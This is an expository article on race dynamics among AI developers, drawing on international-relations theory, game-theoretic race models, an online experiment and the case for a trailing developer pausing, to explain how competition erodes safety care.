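# Race dynamics and alliance formation among AI developers without binding coordination

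## Who is competing, and why no one can enforce a deal

Race dynamics among AI developers are the pressures that lead companies and governments to build advanced AI faster and less carefully than they would if they could count on their rivals to hold back too. No authority can enforce an agreement among all of them. Scholars of international relations have spent decades studying a similar problem, how armed states behave with no government above them, and much of the writing on AI competition borrows their terms. The comparison is limited because companies, unlike states, are subject to governments.

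A frontier developer is a company or state-backed project that builds AI models that are among the most capable. In the United States, the main ones in December 2026 are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models; Meta, which owns Facebook; and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, whose AI unit grew out of his earlier company xAI. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. All of these are companies, although governments buy from, support and regulate them. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five essays on the contest between the United States and China. In one, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, assumes that private firms will stay in the lead and that government agencies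 will get most of their frontier systems from those firms.

### What the developers compete for

Developers compete first for revenue, because it pays for the computing power they need to train and run large models. Few firms can make the necessary chips. Brundage traces most of the supply to Nvidia in the United States, working with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Developers also compete for the small number of researchers who know how to train the largest models, and who take much of that knowledge with them when they change employers. They compete for government support too, which can include contracts, help with security, subsidies and quick permission to build data centres.

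One reason to compete is that a developer might gain a lead so large that rivals could never close it. For example, a developer whose AI did most of the work of AI research might pull further ahead every month. The stakes would be higher between states. In the essays by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage describes a government that believes its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent or open a huge gap in economic growth. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, because a nuclear-armed state can use decoys, keep its systems off networks and vary its procedures, and an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. Fearon's argument is strong for nuclear weapons but doesn't address the economic gap. It may also matter less than it seems for predicting behaviour, because people could race for a decisive lead even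 if none were possible. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about the technology.

### When competition becomes a race

In a race, second place is worth much less than first, however good the runner-up's product is. Competitors also have a reason to take less care, because a rival may get ahead during a month spent on testing or security. Most competition is more like two bakeries on one street. Both can make a living, and a baker who skips the cleaning to open a month early gains little and may lose the business when customers fall ill. Brundage's warning is based on both features of a race. AI is hard to build safely and there are benefits to being first, so he expects developers to cut corners.

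Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a similar definition in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. Their "competitive dynamics" category covered developers or state-like actors that build and deploy AI rapidly for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that this risk would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. The risk also tied for the highest average severity score. With practical safeguards, it was no longer among the five risks to which the panel gave more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures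 summarise opinion, not measured frequencies, but they do show that worry about racing extends well beyond a few campaigners.

How well AI fits the definition is debatable. Several developers sell broadly similar models at the same time, and a company in third place can still find customers, so the market of 2026 only partly meets the condition about rank. The rest of the case for calling it a race is that one developer might gain a decisive lead. Writers on the subject also disagree about what "race" means. Kreps and colleagues did not ask contributors to their edited volume for a common definition, and they cite an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate races between the United States and China alone.

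Sarah Kreps, in her essay there, disputes that speed is the main danger. She argues that states are most likely to blunder into a crisis during a long period in which nobody knows what the others can do, and that fast, visible development could shorten that period. Her case depends on rivals being able to observe one another's progress through signs such as published evaluations and the scale of computing. She concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. This is a large concession, because developers who fear losing their place have good reason to hide what they are doing.

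### Anarchy and self-help

Developers might fail to agree on a slower contest even if all of them would be better off in one. States often fail to make agreements of this kind, and the standard explanation comes from Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) made anarchy a central term of the field. Waltz used the word to mean that no authority above the states has the power to settle their disputes and enforce their agreements. This doesn't imply chaos, since states under anarchy may still trade, keep treaties and live at peace for generations.

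Waltz derives self-help from this. A state that cannot rely on a higher power for its survival has to rely on itself, so it watches what others could do to it and keeps up its own strength. It is wary even of deals that benefit both sides, since the partner may gain more and use the gain against it later. This argument does not need to assume that states are greedy or aggressive. In an earlier book, Waltz called anarchy a permissive cause of war, meaning that wars happen because nothing prevents them. On his account, countries with very different governments end up behaving alike because states that neglect self-help fare badly and others learn from their example.

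Waltz took part of this reasoning from economics, where competition pushes firms into similar conduct that none of them planned. Applying it to AI companies therefore brings it close to its original use, with the important difference that firms in an ordinary market are subject to courts and police.

Realists such as Waltz disagree about how much strength is enough. Defensive realists think a state can become strong enough to be safe and then stop. They expect states to stop well short of dominance if geography, technology or social organisation favours the defender, according to *The Best Defense* in The National Interest. Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, think no amount of strength is enough while anarchy lasts, so great powers keep seeking more. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, surveys 226 years of great power competition and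 finds it endemic to the modern system of industrialised states. A summary of the same title in the magazine India's World quotes his reason: "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

For AI, the disagreement is about whether a developer can ever feel secure in second place. If good cyber defences and existing weapons protect a country against a rival with better models, the defensive realists' hope applies. If a leader in AI could overwhelm those protections, Mearsheimer's view seems more accurate. Critics of the defensive view add that states often cannot tell defensive equipment from offensive, and the same model can find software flaws to repair or to exploit. This ambiguity worsens the security dilemma, in which steps one actor takes to be safer make others less safe.

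Liberal theorists accept that anarchy exists but hold that trade and international institutions can soften its effects. Alexander Wendt, a constructivist, denies that self-help follows from anarchy. In his view, states learned to treat each other as threats and could learn otherwise, for example by coming to see a rival's security as valuable to themselves. Brundage makes a similar but more practical argument, writing that neither Washington nor Beijing has an interest in the other losing control of its AI systems. So the absence of an enforcer makes a deal harder to keep, but it does not prove that every deal will fail.

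### Binding and voluntary coordination

Coordination is binding if an authority can enforce the agreement against a party that breaks it. The European Union's AI Act works this way for companies that sell in Europe. It gives developers of general-purpose models one list of duties, and the European Commission can fine a developer that neglects them up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company that spends money to comply knows that its competitors in the European market risk the same fine if they do not comply.

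A voluntary commitment is a public promise that its maker can change or drop without legal penalty. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. It also does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company could therefore carry out the commitments differently.

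Breaking a voluntary promise can still have consequences. In December 2026 the administration's AI task force met the companies and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord doesn't make it illegal to ignore the deadline, but a company that does so might lose the goodwill of a government whose contracts and permits it wants.

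### Three layers of competition

Whether anyone could make such promises binding depends on who the parties are. A single developer usually competes on several layers at once.

**Company against company inside one country.** Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX are all subject to American courts and Congress, so anarchy in Waltz's sense does not exist among them. Congress could set a common standard of care, or even limit how fast capabilities may grow, and enforce it with fines. As of December 2026 it has passed no such law. Federal agencies have strong powers over individual companies, such as export controls and purchasing, but Trump has said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The companies cannot easily agree to a slowdown by contract, because agreements among competitors to limit output are suspect under antitrust law and a judge might strike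 the contract down instead of enforcing it. The Chinese government can compel DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI more directly, but its rules on generative AI concentrate on registering public services and controlling what they produce, and do not set a common pace of development.

**Company against company across borders.** OpenAI and DeepSeek answer to different governments. Each government can restrain its own company, but doing so may give the foreign one an advantage. Governments also have much less power outside their own borders. American authorities could arrest a Chinese national over the theft of AI trade secrets from Google because he lived in California. It is harder for them to act against Chinese companies that, according to a newspaper report Brundage cites, flew suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American limits on chips. The European Union comes closest to having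 authority over both sides, since American and Chinese companies must follow the AI Act if they want European customers. But a company can stay out of that market, and the Act does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

No authority could enforce a deal between the United States and China, because both can veto action by the United Nations Security Council, the one international body with a general power to order sanctions or force. The American government has also made clear that it does not want such an authority for AI. At a summit in India in February 2026, its delegation, led by White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, promoted "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

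States do make agreements on this layer. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, a promise that rests on each side's interest in keeping it. A formal treaty would add legal weight but no enforcer. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and blatantly violated it, as Brundage recalls in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He still thinks that norms against biological weapons at least slowed their spread to smaller states and non-state groups, and he would like AI inspections modeled on those for nuclear and chemical weapons. Inspectors can report a breach, but punishing a great power still depends on what other states are willing to do.

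The lack of enforcement between states also makes it harder to bind companies. A government that fears falling behind other countries has a reason not to restrict its own developers, and those developers can point to the foreign rival whenever a legislature considers a rule. An American law could stop Anthropic and OpenAI from undercutting each other on safety, but it would not slow DeepSeek. The 2026 calls for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, faced this problem from the start.

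## How competition lowers the care developers take

Even if no authority can slow a developer down, it has reason to be careful, because a disaster with its AI would hurt it too. Competition weakens that incentive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that striving to be first to artificial general intelligence (AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people) risks a race to the bottom on safety, in which each competitor lowers its standards because it expects the others to do the same. Several groups of researchers have built formal models of when this would happen, even among developers who all dread a disaster.

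### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. The teams could be companies or states. Four quantities matter:

- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Safety, s, is how much care a team chooses to take, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions.
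- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Care therefore costs speed.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 to 1.

Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose s = 0.4 has a 60 percent chance of causing one. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. A team with no enmity (e = 0) doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

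The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, there are two teams that know each other's capability. The leader has a capability advantage of Δ and chooses safety s. If the team behind lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s(1 − e) to it, the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success. To overtake the leader by taking less care, it must make up the whole gap, so its own safety must be just below s − Δ, and winning is worth almost s − Δ.

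Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can't take more care than Δ/e without giving the other team a reason to overtake. It has no reason to take less, because it is already winning and extra risk would gain it nothing. The result is:

leader's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

For example, a lead of 0.2 at enmity 0.5 gives a safety of 0.4, and so a 60 percent chance of disaster. The team behind expects 0.2 if it lets the leader win (0.4 × 0.5) and just under 0.2 if it overtakes (0.4 − 0.2), so it does not overtake. At enmity 1, the same lead gives a safety of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. A rival's success is now worth nothing to the team behind, which would overtake if it could do so with any safety above zero. A leader can take full precautions if its lead is at least as large as the enmity, while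 two teams that are exactly level take none.

Both teams in this race know the odds of a disaster and consider it the worst outcome, yet they still end up with a high chance of one. For two bakeries on the same street, e, the level of enmity between competitors, would be close to zero.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when capabilities vary at random. This average depends on what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to teams with the greatest enmity, e = 1. A larger maximum capability µ makes skill matter more compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so with µ = 10 a weak team can rarely catch a strong one by being careless.

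| Chance of disaster when each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is public, a larger field makes it more likely that another team is close behind the leader. When teams know no one's capability, including their own, each team in a large field has only a small chance of winning with a given level of care, so it has less to lose by taking more risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two.

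Disaster is least likely in the model when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that the teams would be better off not knowing. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, however. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the formulas give a 67 percent chance of disaster if capabilities are public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own. In 2013 they thought that real AI research was close to complete ignorance, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers now publish test scores with their new models, which brings them closer to the public case, although they can keep unreleased models secret.

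Armstrong and colleagues advise merging teams, reducing enmity by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and favouring research approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. Secrecy would help in some races, but they concede that it can also destroy the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

Much of this depends on the model's simplifications. In the model, the race has one finish line, the team with the highest score always wins, and care always slows a team down. In practice, some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell.

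### States that cannot be sure of winning

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop the assumption that the competitor with the higher score is certain to win. They model two states that are developing a dangerous military technology. A higher score improves a state's chance of finishing first by an amount that depends on a quantity they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73 percent if it is 5, and 98 percent if it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results for public capabilities approach those of the 2013 model.

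More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer. When two states learn each other's capabilities, the weaker one has little reason to take risks if the gap is wide, but both take less care if it is narrow. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public capabilities made the race safer than private ones when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

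This partly supports Sarah Kreps's case for fast, visible development. She may be right about the early stages of a technology, when even a strong research programme can fail through bad luck. Near the end, when both rivals know which steps remain, visible progress could show them that they are level and push both to hurry.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War cases to illustrate how information affects races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production without offering proof, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. Better information might have prevented that buildup, but information can also speed up a race. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, also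 in 1957, showed Washington that it was slightly behind in a close contest. The United States gave new priority to its own delayed satellite project and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its rivals.

These cases fit the model but don't test it very well. Each was chosen as the one example of a particular combination of a small or large gap with public or private capabilities. Speed and spending clearly increased in the missile and satellite races, but it is harder to tell whether anyone took less care.

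The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, offers better evidence about care. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published their results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the remaining work would take, and it increased funding drastically. In 1945 it went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had made this look very unlikely, but some of the scientists worried until the test was over. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to rising decisiveness, but enmity had also risen because the United States had entered the war. They also cite evidence that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany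 would lose, so fear of a rival can't be the whole explanation.

The 2013 model counts only the winner's care, but a loser can also cause an accident, so Emery-Xu and colleagues add a version in which both states' choices affect the risk. Each state then bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival, so both take less care. If both states affect the risk equally, safety can fall to half its former level when enmity is greatest and there is no information about capabilities. This version fits AI developers better, since all of them train and release models during the race. In the model, a state that is less concerned about disaster also takes more risks, and a more cautious opponent responds by lowering its own safety.

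### When a larger lead or safer technology raises the risk

In the models above, each competitor makes a single decision. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that repeatedly decide whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, with some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can use the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe.

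In the 2013 formula a larger lead always means more safety, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where states can wait before using the technology, the effect of a lead depends on the laggard, the state that is behind. If the laggard is only moderately hostile or not very capable, it doesn't use the technology unless it catches up, so catching up raises the shared risk. A very hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of success gambles on technology it does not yet understand, because this may be its only way to win. In that case catching up lowers the shared risk, since the laggard can now compete with a version it understands better. The leader may also act early and take more risk itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

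A third country that wanted to reduce the danger might therefore help the laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of this advice. They prefer reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model, or using rewards and penalties to keep both states from using the technology too soon.

Safety research can also raise the risk of disaster. In one example, enmity is fairly low (0.3) and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, neither state uses the technology while the gap lasts. If researchers lower that chance to just below 17 percent, both states use their most powerful version at every stage, and the risk over the whole race rises. Further improvements then lower it. The percentages come from illustrative numbers, but the reasoning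 is general. Making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can persuade states to use it when they would otherwise have waited. This is less of a worry between bitter enemies, who may already be using the dangerous version.

For AI, this means a new safety technique reduces risk less if developers respond by releasing models they would otherwise have held back. Safety research may still be worthwhile. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a technique until it reduces the danger substantially, or work on making less powerful versions safer so that states prefer those.

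### Developers that copy success

All these models assume that competitors work out the best response to each other. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better. Players race in pairs through a series of development steps. Every step brings a small benefit, and whoever finishes first gets a large prize. Safe players take precautions that reduce their earnings at every step. Unsafe players skip the precautions and move faster, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Others may also find them out at any step, in which case they earn nothing for it.

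Suppose the prize is close and worth far more than anything the players earn on the way, and unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two safe players finish together and share the prize. Two unsafe players also share it, but they finish sooner, so it is worth 1.5 times as much per unit of time if no setback destroys it. If r is the probability of a setback, the safe pair does better when 1 > 1.5(1 − r), that is, when r is above 33 percent.

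Safe behaviour needs a much higher risk than that to spread by imitation. Suppose players are equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe opponent. A safe player gets half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total, and gets it 1.5 times as fast. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if 1 > 4.5(1 − r), which requires r to be above about 78 percent. In general, the earlier threshold is 1 − 1/speed and the threshold for imitation is 1 − 1/(3 × speed).

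When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would be better off if all players were safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that regulation is useful only there. When the risk is higher, the danger is enough to deter the players, and when it is lower, in what they call the innovation zone, the players are better off taking the risk.

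The innovation zone argument is the weakest part, because "better off" refers to the players' average gains. Han and colleagues report that the results hold if competitors share the losses from a setback. But a catastrophe that mainly hit people outside the race could make unsafe development a net loss for society even at risks far below 33 percent.

If the prize is a long way off, the income from each step counts for more, and unsafe behaviour dies out at lower levels of risk. In that case, Han and colleagues worry that players may be too cautious for their own good. A regulator would need to know how close the prize is, but forecasts of AI progress differ by decades.

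In Han's model, any player can meet any other, but real companies compete with some firms more than others. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the same race on networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. Placing the players on a grid, where each competed with four neighbours, changed the results very little. Unsafe behaviour became much less common on unequal networks, where a few hubs had many connections and most players had few. When the prize was close, the dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear.

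Hubs tended to act safely in these short races, and other players copied them. Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some players always act safely, starting with the best connected, and found that a small number of them could change how the others behaved. In long races, where the prize was distant, fixing only the best-connected player out of a thousand was usually enough to make everyone act safely, even when the players would have gained from more risk. Without these fixed players, unequal networks sometimes sustained unsafe behaviour in long races where safety would have been better for the players.

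These simulations are weak evidence that one large AI company could make the whole industry careful by setting an example. Hubs, the players with the most connections, have influence in the simulations because they take part in more races and so earn more, and other players copy high earners. When the researchers divided each player's earnings by its number of connections, the advantage of unequal networks almost vanished. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so averages over a thousand imitators may not predict their behavior well.

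### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play out such a race online. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people. Their average age was 28.5, and 44 percent were South African.

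Each person played a company in a technology race against one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice and who was ahead. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

Players earned points worth £2 per 100. If both chose Safe, each got 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the 100 points that went to whoever was ahead at the end, or 50 each in a tie.

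Players who chose Unsafe risked losing everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

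Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected Unsafe choices to depend on people's general appetite for risk, which they measured by asking each person to pick one of six gambles. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time on average, and the gambles they picked did not predict their choices.

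The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and people in it chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation, and was only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The conclusion in the paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers had not planned. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their opponents. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Some of this may reflect lasting differences between pairs. In another analysis that allowed for those differences, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds by only about 1.3 for players who had just chosen Safe, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were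 also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis controlled for first-round choices, and not significant when it didn't. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these associations don't show that one round's events caused the next round's choices.

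Each player could expect 59 points if both always chose Safe, and 68 if both always chose Unsafe and had no setback. The risk of a setback reduced the 68 to about 61 in the 10 percent group and 27 in the 60 percent group. Players in the 10 percent group could therefore expect slightly more if both raced. In the 60 percent group, they could expect more than twice as much if both stayed safe, but they still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

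This looks like the pressure that the models describe, but the experiment could not measure how much of it came from competition, because every participant had a rival and there was no group working alone for comparison. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt people who had no part in the decision. That might make a developer more careful out of conscience, or less careful because others would suffer the consequences. The game took minutes, had two players and involved a few pounds. Heads of AI companies have boards, staff, regulators and reputations to consider, and they often don't know how far ahead their rivals are. The experiment makes it more plausible that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but it is not evidence of how large the effect is in the AI industry.

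### The case for pausing from second place

Arguably, the developer in second place should stop racing first, even if trailing developers are tempted to take risks. If it is going to lose whatever it does, losing to a rival that has time to be careful is better for everyone, itself included, than losing to one that is rushing. Once it stops, the leader can slow down too, because it no longer needs the speed to win.

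In the 2013 model, the team behind can gain by making itself weaker. When decisiveness is unlimited, Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this team's expected payoff is (1 − e) × Δ/e as long as Δ/e is below 1, so it rises as the leader pulls away. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the team behind expects 0.2. If the team behind gives up 0.1 of its capability and the leader can see it, the lead grows to 0.3, the leader's safety rises to 0.6, and the payoff of the team behind rises to 0.3. If the lead reaches 0.5, the leader takes full precautions and the team behind expects 0.5, more than double its original payoff.

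The argument works only if the developer has almost no chance of winning, since pausing would give up whatever chance it has. It therefore doesn't apply to the hostile and fairly capable laggard that worries Stafford and colleagues, or to most races with low decisiveness, in which a weaker competitor can still win by luck.

The developer must also prefer a rival's success to a disaster. At enmity 1, a team considers the two equally bad, so the team that is behind gains nothing by stopping, however large the gap is. Rendall and colleagues give a reason to think enmity should be lower, even between the United States and China: a loss of control over superintelligent AI could endanger everyone's survival. A government that regards defeat as just as bad as that would not accept their reasoning.

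The formula holds only if second place is worth little in itself. If a slightly weaker AI still protects a country or earns a company money, a developer that stops gives up benefits that the formula leaves out. This is a serious obstacle for companies in 2026, because a company that paused would lose sales and probably some of its best researchers.

The leader's safety depends on its lead over the nearest team still racing. If the second team pauses and the third does not, that lead grows only by the gap between the second and third teams, so a large gain requires every close competitor to pause. If an American company paused, a Chinese one might become the closest pursuer, or the reverse.

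The leader has to cooperate too. It must be able to see that its rival has stopped, notice in time if the rival starts again, and be confident that it would still win in that case. It must then spend the extra time on safety, which it might not do if it fears a secret project elsewhere or wants the income from an early release. Even then, a pause of a few months achieves little if making advanced AI safe takes years, and a sudden advance could end the race before the leader has used the time it gained.

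A leader might try to create these conditions by racing harder or cutting off its rival's chips, so that the rival sees no point in continuing. This could go badly wrong if the rival is still close enough to gamble. Offering the rival something for staying out is less dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest agreements to share technology with weak laggards or pay them. They point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states without the bomb accepted that they were far behind and received help with peaceful nuclear technology. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but chose not to race. North Korea, which was more hostile, started a weapons programme despite being far behind.

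## How defensive steps by one developer threaten another

Enmity between competitors can grow during a race, though most models of careless racing treat it as fixed. A step that one side takes to protect itself may look to the other like preparation for an attack. The political scientist John Herz named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live side by side without a common authority. Each fears that the others will attack or dominate it, so it acquires more power. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst too. The competition continues because no group ever feels entirely safe.

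Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, notes that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states rarely have such options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before World War I, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that naval superiority would let Germany conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers Grey half right, because Germany did build its navy against Britain but also knew that Britain could seize its colonies and trade in any quarrel.

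Good intentions don't solve the problem, because a government can't prove them. Even if it could, it might change its mind or lose power to people with other aims. Governments also fail to notice that they look threatening. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that the NATO treaty threatened only aggressors. He said any country that felt targeted should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. A government that thinks this way takes every objection to its weapons as proof that the objector has hostile plans. An AI company that considers itself the most careful developer can make the same mistake if it expects rivals to welcome its lead.

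How strongly a state reacts depends on what it could lose by waiting. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore small disturbances in Europe because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor showed its aims, so it interfered early. Google resembles Britain because it has a large income from advertising, while a start-up that falls behind may be unable to pay for its next model. But leaders act on how vulnerable they feel. Google was far richer than OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its managers still treated the chatbot as an emergency.

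### Jervis's four cases

The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether others can tell the two apart. Jervis combines these questions into four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even states that only want safety arm and behave like aggressors | A dilemma exists, but states with moderate demands can all be fairly safe |
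| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is tempting; peaceful states can choose defensive weapons and watch for warning signs | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves |

Jervis thinks that in most periods of history, defence has had the advantage but defensive and offensive preparations have been hard to tell apart. Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, where attack has the advantage and the preparations still look alike, largely because its leaders misjudged their weapons. They thought attack had a big advantage, when in fact Germany and France could both have made themselves secure with strong defences.

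Nuclear missiles illustrate the difference between the rows. A land-based missile could destroy a city in retaliation or hit the enemy's missiles in a first strike, so each side had to worry when the other built more. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were of little use for finding and sinking other submarines, so each superpower could build as many as it liked without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. A peaceful state could also give up research on hunting submarines, although Jervis noted that without this research it might not know whether its own submarines were safe.

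Between countries, attack has the advantage in AI if a lead lets one country cripple another's defences or economy before the other can respond. Among companies in the same country, the nearest equivalent is a lead that lets one take its rivals' customers, investors and staff until they cannot catch up.

**Buying computing power** belongs in the top row, because the same chips can train a customer-service model or a tool for breaking into networks. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by examining a country's military and economic secrets. Rivals can still estimate how much computing power a developer has. Jervis thought that the level of arms spending gave some evidence of intentions when the type of weapon did not, but he warned that a frightened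 state may also spend a lot. Rivals can respond slowly if extra chips bring only a somewhat better product, but they have much less time if those chips could run AI that speeds up AI research.

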